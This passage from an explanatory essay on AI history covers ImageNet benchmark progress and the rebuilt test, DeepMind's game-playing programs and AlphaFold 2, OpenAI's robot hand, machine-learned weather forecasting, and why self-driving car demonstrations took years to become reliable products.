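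Krizhevsky and colleagues predicted that results would improve "simply by waiting for faster GPUs and bigger datasets". The winning error did continue to fall:

| Year | Winner | Top-five error |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | NEC and partners (hand-designed features) | 28.2% |
| 2012 | AlexNet, without extra pictures | 16.4% |
| 2013 | Clarifai, without extra pictures | 11.7% |
| 2014 | GoogLeNet | 6.7% |
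| 2015 | ResNet | 3.6% |
| 2017 | SENet | 2.3% |

The later winners had new designs as well as faster hardware, so the table doesn't show that waiting for faster hardware would have been enough. Russakovsky and colleagues tried to separate the two causes in a related task, finding every object in a picture. The best score rose from 22.6% to 43.9% between 2013 and 2014. In their comparisons, each addition of training pictures raised scores by one to four points, while one team gained almost six by changing its method and keeping the same data. Nguyen writes that researchers in this field can predict some regularities, including the benefit of more computation, but only within closely related settings.

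According to *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), a trained person has an error rate of about 5% on the same task, and ResNet was the first winner to do better. The 5% figure came mainly from one researcher, who had practised on several hundred of the pictures. People's mistakes on such a test include confusing similar breeds of dog, which is a poor measure of how well they see.

### Earlier and simultaneous successes

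Convolutional networks had been in commercial use for more than a decade by 2012. *Reading Checks with Multilayer Graph Transformer Networks* (Le Cun, Bottou and Bengio) describes a complete system for reading bank cheques. A network recognised the individual characters, and a second component chose the most probable reading of the whole amount. The system was reading several million cheques a day, according to *Gradient-Based Learning Applied to Document Recognition* (LeCun, Bottou and colleagues, 1998). LeCun, Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton wrote in a 2015 review that it was reading over 10% of all cheques in the United States by the late 1990s.

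Reading cheques was a stronger real-world result than anything AlexNet achieved in 2012, because real payments depended on it. But cheques are much more predictable than photographs. The amount is in a known place and uses ten digits and a few other marks, and a bank can send doubtful cases to a clerk. Success with cheques therefore gave little reason to expect that a similar network could tell a leopard from a jaguar. Nobody could have tested that properly at the time, because no collection of labelled photographs was large enough and there was not enough computing power.

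In 2011 a Swiss group led by Jürgen Schmidhuber had also won a contest in recognising German traffic signs, using convolutional networks on graphics processors. Its system made fewer errors than the people who took the same test. Krizhevsky and colleagues acknowledged that their design resembled the Swiss group's. But traffic signs are easier to recognise than the ImageNet categories, because the law fixes their shapes and colours and the contest used only 43 kinds.

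Neural speech recognition reached phones slightly before AlexNet won. In July 2012 Google released a version of Android that used a neural network for voice search and dictation. The network estimated which speech sound each short stretch of a recording contained, and the rest of the recogniser worked much as before. A paper that year by researchers from Toronto, Microsoft, Google and IBM reported that the network got 12.3% of words wrong on Google's voice queries, compared with 16.0% for the older method, even though the older method had more training data. The improvement went into a product that many people already used. In 2021, AI100's *SQ2. What are the most important advances in AI?*, part of a Stanford-based review of the field, described voice assistants such as Siri and Alexa as nearly ubiquitous and partly credited better recognition.

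AlexNet was a contest entry, but products followed quickly. In May 2013 Google let users search their unlabelled photographs by content, using a network modelled on AlexNet. If the turning point means the first commercial success of a learned network, it came in the 1990s with networks that read cheques. The 2012 contest matters more for its effect on other researchers. Most of the 24 teams that entered in 2013 used convolutional networks, as did almost all of the 36 in 2014.

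### The rebuilt test

Models could have become good at the contest's pictures without becoming equally good at recognising objects in other pictures. To test this, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built a new test set for *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), following the original procedure. They took Flickr pictures uploaded in about the same years as the originals, gave Mechanical Turk workers nearly the same instructions, and chose ten pictures for each of the 1,000 categories. They then tested dozens of existing models, mainly by how often their first guess was right. Accuracy was about 11 to 14 percentage points lower than on the original test set, but the models ranked in nearly the same order.

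| Model | Original test | New test | Rank on original | Rank on new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PNASNet (large) | 82.9% | 72.2% | 1 | 3 |
| NASNet (large) | 82.5% | 72.2% | 4 | 1 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 21 | 21 |
| VGG-19 | 74.2% | 61.9% | 43 | 44 |
| AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 64 | 64 |
| Fisher vectors | 35.1% | 24.1% | 65 | 65 |

The runner-up's entry in 2012 used Fisher vectors. Recht and colleagues warn that their own Fisher vector model was weaker than the published ones, so the exact gap is unreliable. Still, AlexNet kept a lead of about 20 points on photographs that nobody had used before.

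Chance cannot explain the fall, because with 10,000 pictures it would shift a score by only about one point. A likelier suspect was overfitting to the test. For years, researchers had kept the designs that did well on the same pictures, and some of those designs may have suited only those pictures. In that case the newest models should have lost the most, as they came after the most rounds of selection. Recht and colleagues found the reverse. The scores lay close to the line

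new accuracy = 1.11 × original accuracy − 20.2

with both accuracies in percentage points. A model with 70% on the original test would get about 57.5% on the new one, and a model with 80% would get about 68.6%, so a lead of 10 points became one of 11. The researchers admit that they could not rule out a kind of overfitting that costs every model the same amount.

They thought the main cause was small differences in how people had chosen the pictures. To test this, they made three versions of the new set from the same pool. All the pictures had correct labels, but the versions differed in the average share of workers who had picked each picture as an example of its category. When the average share was 73%, accuracy was 11.8 points lower than on the original test. At 85% it was 3.2 points lower, and at 93% it was 2.1 points higher. The choice of version made more difference to a score than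 the choice among nearly all the networks developed since AlexNet.

In 2020 Logan Engstrom, Andrew Ilyas and colleagues found a statistical reason for much of the fall. Recht's team had tried to match the original pictures by the share of workers who picked each one, but estimated that share from about ten votes per picture. The pool contained many unclear pictures, and some got a high share by luck, so the new test included too many of them. Correcting for this left about 3.6 of the 11.7 points unexplained.

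### Level and ranking

In these experiments, the share of pictures a system got right depended heavily on how people had selected them. Even so, the systems ranked in almost the same order on both tests.

A simple model from Recht and colleagues shows how this can happen. Suppose that a program with skill *s* labels a picture of difficulty *t* correctly with probability Φ(*s* − *t*), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1. If the difficulties in a test follow a normal distribution with mean *m* and standard deviation *d*, the program's expected accuracy is

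Φ((*s* − *m*) / √(*d*² + 1))

If *d* = 1, two programs with skills of 1.5 and 1.0 score about 86% and 76% on a test with mean difficulty *m* = 0. If *m* rises to 0.5, their scores fall to about 76% and 64%. The better program stays ahead because *m* and *d* are the same for both. Recht and colleagues offer this model only as an illustration. It assumes that the same pictures are hard for every program. If that is false, the ranking can change.

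Researchers choosing between two designs mostly need to know which performs better, but someone who wants to use a program needs to know how accurate it will be on their own pictures. A wildlife reserve, for example, has to know how many of its animals a program will identify correctly before it can replace the person who sorts its photographs. The same applies to medical image systems in clinics and to tests of AI agents.

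Even an accurate average can mislead a user, because accuracy varies between categories. For each category, Russakovsky and colleagues took the best result from any entry between 2012 and 2014. The average accuracy was 94.6%, and 121 categories reached 100%. Accuracy on the hardest categories, which included hooks, water bottles and restaurants, was as low as 59%.

The rebuilt test was also a mild one, since its pictures came from the same website as the originals. In 2019, Andrei Barbu, David Mayo and colleagues published a harder test, ObjectNet, for which they paid people to photograph household objects in their own homes, at unusual angles and in unusual places. Accuracy was 40 to 45 percentage points lower than on ImageNet. Many of the ObjectNet pictures were deliberately odd, so accuracy in an ordinary home probably lies between the two results.

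A model's ranking on ImageNet is good evidence of how it will rank on other web photographs, but weaker evidence of how it will rank on practical tasks on a farm, in a forest or in a laboratory. Simon Kornblith and others retrained ImageNet models on other collections, mostly research benchmarks, and found that the better models usually stayed ahead. In *Does Progress on ImageNet Transfer to Real-World Datasets?* (2023), Alex Fang, Kornblith and Ludwig Schmidt repeated the exercise on six sets of pictures that people had collected to solve a practical problem, such as identifying animals in photographs from automatic cameras. The models' accuracy on ImageNet ranged from 57% to 83%, but on several of the six sets, a higher ImageNet score brought no consistent improvement.

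There is good reason to call 2012 a turning point in method. A general learning procedure beat decades of hand-designed features on varied photographs, its advantage grew with the number of categories, and the result held on new pictures. The network's top-five error of 15.3% did not measure how often it would be right in a particular job. The contest also did not show that the method would work where labelled examples are scarce. The Toronto team called the labelled collection "the essential missing ingredient", and few other tasks had a comparable one. A robot that handles objects, for instance, cannot learn from photographs alone how hard to grip a cup. In 2021, AI100 found that image and language systems were common in consumer products, while most types of robot were still not in use outside the laboratory.

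## Did the methods that mastered games solve problems outside them?

AlexNet learned from photographs that people had already labelled. Many tasks have no such labels, because nobody knows the best action at each moment and the effect of an action may appear much later. Reinforcement learning trains a program for these tasks by letting it try actions, giving it a numerical reward and gradually changing its behaviour to increase that reward. From 2013 the London company DeepMind, which Google bought in 2014, used reinforcement learning to build programs that beat expert players at video games and Go. Its protein program AlphaFold 2 followed in 2020, and people often cite it as proof that the methods behind the game-playing programs also work on scientific problems.

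### How the game players learned

*Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2013) describes a program that learned to play seven games for the Atari 2600, a home console popular around 1980. The program received only the screen image, the score and the list of possible joystick actions. The researchers shrank each image to 84 by 84 grey pixels and gave the program the last four at once, because a single image doesn't show which way a ball is moving. A small convolutional network then estimated how much reward each action would eventually bring.

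Training used the fact that these estimates should agree with each other. If *Q*(*s*, *a*) is the value of taking action *a* in situation *s*, then on average

*Q*(*s*, *a*) = *r* + γ × max *Q*(*s*′, *a*′)

where *r* is the immediate reward, *s*′ is the next situation, the maximum is over the actions *a*′ available there, and γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Suppose the network values a shot at 5, the shot earns 1 point, and the best action on the next screen has a value of 6. With γ = 0.99, the right-hand side is 6.94, so training raises the estimate of 5 towards it. The program began with random actions and made fewer of them as its estimates improved. It also stored its last million steps and learned from random samples of them, because consecutive screens are almost identical. When the researchers switched this storage off, performance deteriorated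 severely, according to Google Research's *From Pixels to Actions*.

The program used the same design and settings for every game, and it beat all earlier learning programs on six of the seven games and a human expert on three. In 2015 an improved version reached about the level of a professional games tester across 49 games. A few games stayed hard, including Montezuma's Revenge, in which a player must complete a long series of moves before scoring any points. *Learning to Play* (2026) dates success on all 57 games of the usual test set to 2020.

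The range of games mattered because an earlier success had not carried over to other games. In the 1990s, a program called TD-Gammon learned backgammon by playing against itself and reached the level of the best players. Mnih and colleagues recall that the same method did less well at chess, Go and checkers, and that many researchers concluded it worked only in backgammon, perhaps because the dice forced the program to explore different positions.

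Go was much harder than the Atari games. A player has about 250 legal moves in a typical position and a game lasts about 150 moves, so a program cannot examine every continuation. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) explains how DeepMind's AlphaGo reduced the search. DeepMind first trained a policy network to predict the moves of strong human players, using 30 million positions from an internet Go server. The network predicted the human's move 57% of the time, compared with 44% for the best earlier program. A copy of this network then played against earlier versions of itself, and training made the moves from won games more likely and those from lost games less likely. The improved copy beat the original in more than 80% of games.

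A second network, the value network, estimated who would win from a given position. When the team trained it on human games, it memorised the results. Its average squared error was 0.19 on the training positions but 0.37 on new ones. Successive positions in a game differ by only one stone and share the same result, so millions of positions contained far fewer independent examples. The team therefore generated 30 million self-play games and took one position from each. The error was then 0.226 on the training positions and 0.234 on new ones, so the network had almost stopped memorising. People had not played enough games to do this, but the program could generate as many as the team needed.

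During a match, AlphaGo mainly explored moves that the policy network gave a high probability. It evaluated the resulting positions with the value network and quick simulated games, then played the move it had explored most. It won 494 of 495 games against other Go programs and beat Fan Hui, the European champion, 5–0. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol 4–1.

### Toy results or tests of a method

These programs depended on features of games that most work lacks. The rules of Go determine what follows from each move, so a computer can simulate the game perfectly. Practice requires only computing time, and a bad move in practice harms nobody. The score or final result is an unambiguous measure of how well the program did.

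Quanta Magazine's *Why Artificial Intelligence Like AlphaZero Has Trouble With the Real World* (2018) quoted researchers on why the methods that mastered games were hard to apply elsewhere. Chelsea Finn, who trained robot arms at Berkeley, pointed out that all the results came from settings "where you can perfectly simulate the world". Her robot arm learned basic movements in simulation, but the simulation missed the details of touch, so the arm still had to practice screwing caps onto real bottles. Pedro Domingos of the University of Washington stressed that goals are hard to state. A chess program can count a win as plus one and a loss as minus one, but a self-driving car has to be prompt, obey the law and give the right weight to human life.

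The article also presented hidden information as an obstacle, since chess and Go players see the whole board. This turned out to be the weaker part of its case, because programs also succeeded at games with hidden information. Libratus had already beaten four professional poker players in 2017, and in 2019 DeepMind's AlphaStar reached the top league of StarCraft II, a war game in which players see only part of the map. Both programs still had an exact simulator of their game and a clear result at the end of it.

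DeepMind answered that it had always regarded games as a test. In the January 2016 Google blog post *AlphaGo*, it called games the perfect platform for developing algorithms quickly and said it hoped to extend its general-purpose methods to important real-world problems. Later results partly supported the claim of generality. AlphaGo Zero learned without any human games and won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated Lee Sedol. Its successor AlphaZero used the same method to beat the best programs at chess and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. TD-Gammon's method had failed to carry over to other games in this way. But chess and shogi, like Go, have exact rules and a clear winner, so success in them could not answer Finn or Domingos.

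A Quanta Magazine article mentioned protein folding as a real problem that resembled a game. Volunteers had been playing an online game called Foldit since 2008, scoring points for stable protein shapes, and the article suggested that a program might learn by trying to beat its own best score. DeepMind later worked on protein folding, but it used a different method.

### The protein-folding problem

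A protein is a chain of amino acids, which come in 20 common kinds. The chain folds into a shape that largely determines what the protein does in the body. Biologists can read a protein's sequence of amino acids cheaply from DNA, but finding its shape can take months or years of laboratory work. Jumper, Evans and colleagues (2021) reported in *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* that the shapes of around 100,000 proteins were known, compared with billions of sequences. Researchers had been trying for more than 50 years to calculate the shape from the sequence.

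One approach simulated the forces between the atoms. This took too much computation for even moderately large proteins, and small errors in the physics could lead to the wrong shape. By about 2010, many researchers had turned instead to statistical evidence from evolution, according to *Starting at Go*, a review of the field's history. If two amino acids touch in the folded protein, a change in one often accompanies a change in the other. For example, a positive and a negative charge may attract each other in one species, while the two charges are swapped in a related species. Two positions that vary together across many species are therefore probably close in the folded protein, even if they are far apart along the chain.

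The field also had an unusually good test, the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction (CASP), which has run every two years since 1994. Its organisers collect proteins whose structures laboratories have recently determined but not published, and give entrants only the sequences. Lupas, Pereira and colleagues, who helped to judge the 2020 contest, describe it as doubly blind in *The breakthrough in protein structure prediction* (2021), because entrants do not know the answers and assessors do not know whose predictions they are judging. Each contest uses new proteins, so nobody can spend years choosing designs that happen to suit the test, as researchers might have done with the ImageNet pictures.

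### How AlphaFold 2 works

AlphaFold 2 first searches databases for related sequences from other organisms and lines them up in a table, with a row for each sequence and a column for each position in the chain. If laboratories have solved the structures of related proteins, it can use those too. It then creates a second table with an entry for every pair of amino acids, where it builds up information about their relative positions.

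A network of 48 similar blocks, called the Evoformer, then revises both tables. Evidence that two columns vary together changes the entry for that pair, and the pair entries affect how the network processes the sequences. The blocks also compare pairs in groups of three. If amino acid A is close to B and B is close to C, then A cannot be far from C, so the network can use the entries for any two of the pairs to correct the third.

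The next part of the program produces a shape. It starts with every amino acid as a separate piece at the same point, then calculates how to move and rotate each one. It may break the chain temporarily, which lets it adjust every part at once. The program then feeds its result back into the network and repeats the process. Jumper and colleagues tracked the intermediate shapes and found that some proteins reached their final form within the network's first few blocks. A small protein from the virus that causes COVID-19 changed shape several times and needed nearly all the blocks. AlphaFold 2 also estimates how reliable each part of the shape is.

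DeepMind trained the network on structures from the Protein Data Bank, a public archive where laboratories deposit their results, and corrected it according to how far the predicted positions of atoms were from the measured ones. The network then predicted about 350,000 structures that no laboratory had determined. The team kept the higher-confidence predictions and trained a new network on both these and the measured structures. This improved accuracy considerably, though training on measured structures alone also gave good results. The two main stages of training took about 11 days.

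### The result at CASP14

The 14th contest took place between May and July 2020. AlphaFold 2's median error for the backbone, the main line of the chain, was 0.96 ångströms (Å), compared with 2.8 Å for the next best group. A carbon atom is about 1.4 Å wide. With all the atoms included, the errors were 1.5 Å and 3.5 Å. The measure leaves out the worst-fitting 5% of each protein for every entrant.

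CASP also ranks groups by how far their predictions score above the average entry, summed over all targets. DeepMind scored 244.0, and the second group, led by David Baker at the University of Washington, scored 92.1. *An Overview of Alphafold's Breakthrough* reports that nearly two-thirds of DeepMind's predictions were comparable in quality to experimental structures. Lupas and colleagues found that DeepMind's models were often essentially indistinguishable from the experimental structures.

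Jumper and colleagues then tested the program on structures that laboratories had released after the training data ended. On 3,144 chains without a close relative in the training data, the median backbone error was 1.46 Å. This is higher than at CASP14, but the two figures are not directly comparable. CASP14 mostly scored compact sections of proteins separately, while this test also counted errors in how the sections fit together. The program's estimates of its own reliability had a correlation of 0.76 with its true accuracy. Biologists need such estimates because they have no known structure to check against when they study an unsolved protein.

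Accuracy fell substantially when the databases contained fewer than about 30 related sequences. The program was also much less accurate on proteins that get their shape mainly from contact with other proteins. It predicts the shape most likely to appear in the Protein Data Bank, but many proteins move between several shapes as they work.

### What biologists have done with it

Some of the first uses also tested the predictions independently. In X-ray crystallography, researchers fire X-rays at a protein crystal and measure the resulting pattern of spots, but the pattern lacks some of the information needed to work out the protein's structure. An approximate model of the protein can supply a starting estimate of what is missing. The calculation normally fails if the model is badly wrong, so success is evidence that the prediction was good. Andrei Lupas told *Nature* in 2020 that a prediction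 from the contest had given his group a structure in half an hour, after a decade of failed attempts.

DeepMind next applied AlphaFold to nearly all human proteins. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction for the human proteome* reports that only 35% of these proteins had any entry in the Protein Data Bank, often for just a fragment. AlphaFold's confident predictions covered 58% of the amino acids in human proteins. In 2022 DeepMind and the European Bioinformatics Institute extended their free database to more than 200 million predictions. Biologists use these to choose experiments and to interpret blurred images from electron microscopes. In one project, researchers combined predictions with microscope images to build a far more complete model of the nuclear pore, which controls what enters and leaves the cell nucleus.

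In 2023 Thomas Terwilliger and colleagues compared many of the program's predictions with crystallographic data and found errors even in parts the program had rated highly reliable. They concluded that predictions are valuable hypotheses that speed up laboratory work but cannot replace it. Demis Hassabis and John Jumper of DeepMind shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry with Baker.

### AlphaFold's debt to AlphaGo

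In an essay for the tenth anniversary of the Lee Sedol match, Hassabis (2026) wrote that AlphaGo was a sign that the techniques to begin tackling real-world scientific problems now existed. But DeepMind's Go and protein programs learn in different ways, so the second was not simply the first applied to proteins.

| | AlphaGo | AlphaFold 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Training material | Human games, then self-play | Measured structures, then some of its own predictions |
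| What training rewards | Winning the game | Placing atoms close to their measured positions |
| Supply of new examples | Unlimited, since the rules give the result of every game | Limited by the pace of laboratory work |
| Search through alternatives | Yes, before every move | No, it refines a single shape |
| Built-in knowledge | The rules and simple features of the board | Geometry, and related sequences from other species |

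AlphaFold 2 learned from examples with correct answers, as AlexNet did, and did not use reinforcement learning. That makes its training closer to AlexNet's than to AlphaGo's self-play. It also trained on its own predictions, which is a little like self-play, except that the rules of Go determine who won a finished game and there is no rule for confirming that a predicted protein structure is right. Jumper and colleagues trace other parts of the design to image recognition and language processing.

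AlphaGo and AlphaFold 2 both use deep neural networks and a lot of computing power, and both repeatedly improve a first estimate. Three of the AlphaGo paper's 20 authors, including Hassabis, are also authors on the AlphaFold 2 paper. AlphaGo may well have given DeepMind the money, staff and confidence to attempt protein folding. That would be a real influence, but not evidence that skill at Go, or the method for learning it, carries over to biology.

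AlphaZero's method has had some success outside games. In 2023 DeepMind's AlphaDev, which learned in a similar way, found faster routines for sorting short lists of numbers, and programmers added them to a widely used C++ library. This was a real-world result, but the problem resembled a game because a computer can run any candidate routine, check that it sorts correctly and measure its speed.

### The robot hand

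Robots are a harder test because practice on a real machine is slow and wears it out. To avoid this, Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues at OpenAI trained a five-fingered robot hand entirely in simulation (*Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, 2019). Ordinary software calculated which faces of the cube to turn, so the hand only had to make the turns without dropping the cube. It learned to do this by reinforcement learning, using the equivalent of about 13,000 years of simulated practice.

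The researchers knew their simulation was wrong in many details, such as the friction between the cube's parts, so they trained the program on many simulations. Training began with a single version, and whenever the program did well, the software widened the range of conditions, including the cube's size and weight and the strength of gravity. A program that could cope with all of these might cope with the real hand as one more variation.

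A vision network trained without this variation misjudged the cube's orientation by 4° on simulated images and by 129° on real ones. With it, the errors were 6.5° and 7.8°. The team also compared versions of the control program on a simpler task, turning a block to a series of requested positions, with a maximum of 50 successes in a row.

| Training conditions | Average successes in simulation | Average successes on the real hand |
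|---|---|---|
| Variation set by hand | 42.5 | 2.7 |
| Automatic variation, same training time | 40.5 | 13.3 |
| Automatic variation, longest training | 46.7 | 32.0 |

The first version scored slightly better than the second in simulation but much worse on the real hand. The ranking reversed here, whereas on the rebuilt ImageNet test it stayed nearly the same even though scores fell. One reason is that the simulated test used the same manually set variation that the first version had trained on.

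On the real Rubik's cube, the best version of the program completed a sequence of 26 face turns in 2 of 10 trials. It completed the first half of the sequence, which had 15 of the turns, in 6 of 10. These trials used a cube with built-in sensors that reported the angles of its faces. When the program had to read the angles from camera images, it completed the first half twice and never completed the full sequence. Almost every scrambled cube needs fewer than 26 turns, so the full test was close to the worst case. With only 10 trials, 2 successes are compatible with a true success rate from about 3% to 56%.

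The work produced real skill from simulated practice. The hand kept turning the cube when the researchers put a rubber glove on it or tied some of its fingers together, though they did not measure how often. But it usually dropped the cube before finishing, so it was not ready for practical work. OpenAI had closed its robotics team by 2021, and co-founder Wojciech Zaremba said progress was faster in areas with plenty of data.

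Simulation can be enough when engineers can measure its errors. In 2023 a team at the University of Zurich reported that a small drone had beaten three champion pilots, winning 15 of 25 races. The drone had learned in a simulator that the team corrected using recordings of real flights. However, a drone doesn't touch anything in flight, whereas the hand's simulation was inaccurate about contact.

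### Weather forecasting

A conventional weather forecast starts from an estimate of the current state of the atmosphere. A supercomputer then uses the laws of physics to calculate how the air will move, warm and cool over the following days. Machine-learned models replace this calculation. They learn from ERA5, a reconstruction of the world's weather since 1940 made by the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). Typically, a model learns to use the atmosphere's recent state to predict its state six hours later. Applying the model 40 times in succession gives a ten-day forecast.

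By 2023 Nvidia, Huawei and Google had each published such a model. Google DeepMind's GraphCast was more accurate than ECMWF's main physics-based forecast on about 90% of 1,380 combinations of weather variable, height and time ahead. ECMWF then built its own model, the Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS), described in *AIFS* (2024). It began regular operation alongside the physics model on 25 February 2025. According to *An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (2025), AIFS outperformed the physics model for the vast majority of variables and times ahead, and its forecasts were ready sooner.

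This first version may understate the strongest winds even though its average accuracy is high, because ECMWF trained it to minimise squared error. If a storm may strike either of two places, forecasting a weak storm spread over both produces a smaller squared error than forecasting a sharp one in the wrong place. A set of separate forecasts can show both possibilities. On 1 July 2025 ECMWF (2025) introduced a version that produces 51 forecasts at a time. It outperformed physics-based models by up to 20% on many measures, including surface temperature, though it worked at a lower resolution than the physics model.

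Daily use also revealed a fault that slides from ECMWF (2026) describe as "rain pox", blobs of impossible rainfall far from any real weather system. One cause was an update to the physics model that changed its soil moisture values. AIFS takes its starting conditions from that model, and the new values differed from those it was trained on. ECMWF therefore had to adapt AIFS before the next large update of the physics model. ECMWF's *Adapting the AIFS for 50r1* reports that some forecasts still became less accurate, most of all in the Arctic.

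The second version of AIFS went into operation on 12 May 2026, as ECMWF's *Confirmation* (2026) had announced, and added forecasts of ocean waves and snow cover. *Representing the Surface Ocean in ECMWF's data-driven forecasting system AIFS* (2026) compared its wave heights with buoy and satellite measurements. Medium-range errors were about 10% lower than those of the centre's physics-based wave forecasts, so a five-day forecast was roughly as good as a four-day forecast had been. When the new version went into operation, ECMWF stopped its experimental runs of GraphCast and three other outside models. It still runs the physics model, which provides the starting conditions for AIFS.

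Weather forecasting is in some ways a clearer example than protein folding of AI moving from toy problems to real-world results, because a public service now issues AI forecasts every day and they can soon be checked against the actual weather. But it owes even less to the methods that mastered games, since the forecasting system AIFS learned from records of past weather rather than by trial and error.

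### Data and an independent score

The successes outside games all had either a large supply of examples or an accurate way to generate them. AlphaGo and AlphaDev could generate their own because a computer could calculate the exact result of each attempt. AlphaFold 2 and AIFS could not, but they could use data that public institutions had spent decades collecting. The Protein Data Bank dates from 1971, and repeating the experiments behind it would cost billions of dollars. OpenAI had neither an accurate simulator of touch nor a comparable archive of hands manipulating objects.

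They also had a measure of success that the developers did not control. CASP had been running for 26 years when AlphaFold 2 won it, and meteorologists had long checked forecasts against observations. The robot hand had a clear measure too, which was whether it dropped the cube. This showed the researchers how much performance their program lost outside the simulation, but it did not give the program the experience it lacked.

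These are only a few cases, and most are well known because they succeeded, so they cannot show how often a method will work when both conditions hold. They help explain why AI learned to predict protein structures and weather before it could do many tasks that people find easier. Laboratories keep producing new structures to predict, and each day's weather tests the previous forecasts. A company that follows a program's advice on strategy may wait years for the outcome, and it will never see what would have happened if it had ignored the advice.

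## Why can a working demonstration be years away from a working product?

In October 2005 a car drove itself 132 miles across the Mojave Desert. The public could not order a driverless taxi until fifteen years later, when Waymo, a sister company of Google, opened a service in part of Phoenix. It took that long even though the developers had billions of dollars to spend and driving gives much quicker feedback than business strategy, because a crash is obvious at once. Much of the delay came from the work of making a car that could complete a drive reliable enough that it almost never failed.

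### Desert races and forecasts

In 2004 the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military, offered $1 million for the first vehicle to drive itself along a 142-mile desert course. Fifteen vehicles set off and none finished. The best, from Carnegie Mellon University, got stuck after a little over seven miles. DARPA doubled the prize the next year, and five of the 23 starters finished. Stanford's car, Stanley, won in just under seven hours. In 2007 six vehicles completed a 60-mile course on a former air base, where they had to obey traffic rules among other cars.

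The organisers had simplified the task by closing the desert course to other traffic and giving each team a list of positions that marked the route. Even earlier, in 1995, a Carnegie Mellon computer had steered a minivan on public roads for 98.2% of the 2,849 miles from Pittsburgh to San Diego. Researchers worked the pedals throughout and steered for the other 50 miles or so.

Google began its own project in 2009, with leading members of the Stanford and Carnegie Mellon teams. In 2012 its co-founder Sergey Brin said that ordinary people would be able to use self-driving cars within five years. In 2016 the president of the taxi company Lyft predicted that self-driving cars would provide most of its rides within five years, and Elon Musk promised that a Tesla would cross the United States by itself by the end of 2017. In 2019 Musk forecast a million driverless Tesla taxis in 2020. None of these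 products arrived by the predicted date. A demonstration did come within Brin's five years. In 2015 a Google car carried a blind man, alone, through the streets of Austin.

### A hundred steps at 99%

A drive, like most other work, consists of many steps that all have to go right. If each step succeeds independently with probability *p*, then all *n* steps succeed with probability *p*ⁿ. For 100 steps that are each 99% reliable, this is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%.

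| Reliability of each step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | 0.003% | Practically zero |
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

A demonstration needs only one success. A developer who films five attempts at the task with a 37% success rate has a 90% chance of recording at least one. For a product that works 99% of the time, the developer has to cut failures from one step in 100 to one in 10,000, a hundredfold improvement that a video of one successful run would not show.

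The 37% figure is for a system that fails independently at each step and cannot recover from errors. In practice, failures are rarely fully independent. If they cluster in a few bad runs, for instance in heavy rain, more than 37% of runs will succeed. Recovery also raises the success rate. A system that notices and repairs nine errors out of ten raises its effective reliability per step from 99% to 99.9%, and so completes 90% of its runs.

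Human drivers set a high standard. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers, found that human drivers in the cities it studied have 4.06 police-reportable crashes per million miles, or one in about 246,000 miles, according to Collision Repair Mag's *Autonomous Advancement*. A car that crashed once every 10,000 miles would have roughly a 75% chance of crossing the United States without a crash, yet it would crash about 25 times as often as people do.

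### 275 million miles

Deaths are much rarer than crashes, so measuring their rate takes far more driving. *Driving to Safety*, a RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Paddock (2016), calculated how much. US drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. If a car has a probability *F* of a fatal failure in each mile, its chance of driving *n* miles without one is (1 − *F*)ⁿ. This is the same formula as for the hundred steps, with each mile as a step.

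To show with 95% confidence that the car is no worse than human drivers, its record has to be so good that a car with exactly the human rate would match it by luck only 5% of the time:

(1 − 0.0000000109)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms of both sides gives

*n* = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − 0.0000000109) = 2.996 / 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles

One trip is enough to demonstrate a self-driving car, but showing that it is safe takes far more driving. "Driving to Safety", a 2016 RAND report, calculated that self-driving cars would have to travel 275 million miles without a fatality to show with 95% confidence that their fatality rate is no higher than that of human drivers. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance. By the end of 2015, Google's test cars had driven about 1.3 million miles by themselves.

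This is the best case, because it assumes no deaths. With one death, the required distance rises to about 435 million miles. Kalra and Paddock also calculated the distances for two more demanding claims, and for injuries and crashes as well as deaths. In the last row, the test has an 80% chance of detecting the improvement if it is real.

| What the test has to show, with 95% confidence | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
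|---|---|---|---|
| The car is no worse than people, if none occurs | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The car's own rate, to within 20% | 8.8 billion miles | 125 million | 51 million |
| The car is 20% better than people | 11 billion miles | 161 million | 65 million |

The second row follows from random variation in the number of deaths. For a count of *x* deaths, the margin of error is about 1.96/√*x* of the count, so a 20% margin requires about 96 deaths. At the death rate for human drivers, that takes 8.8 billion miles. Larger differences between self-driving cars and human drivers are easier to detect, which is why researchers can already compare injury rates.

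Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone could not establish the safety of self-driving cars before they went on sale. They recommended simulation, pilot studies and rules that regulators would revise as evidence arrived. Frequent software changes add to the difficulty because, strictly, a safety record applies only to the version that did the driving.

### Situations that no test set contains

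Suppose 1,000 kinds of odd situation each occur once in 10 million miles, and a car mishandles all of them. It would meet one about every 10,000 miles. A million miles of testing would reveal only about 95 of the 1,000 kinds. If engineers corrected all 95, the car would still fail about 90% as often as before. The numbers are invented, but they show how a car can pass every known test and still be unsafe.

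In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi from Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi hit her and stopped, but its software misread the accident as a side collision and pulled the car over, dragging her about 20 feet. California suspended Cruise's permits, and General Motors stopped funding the service in December 2024.

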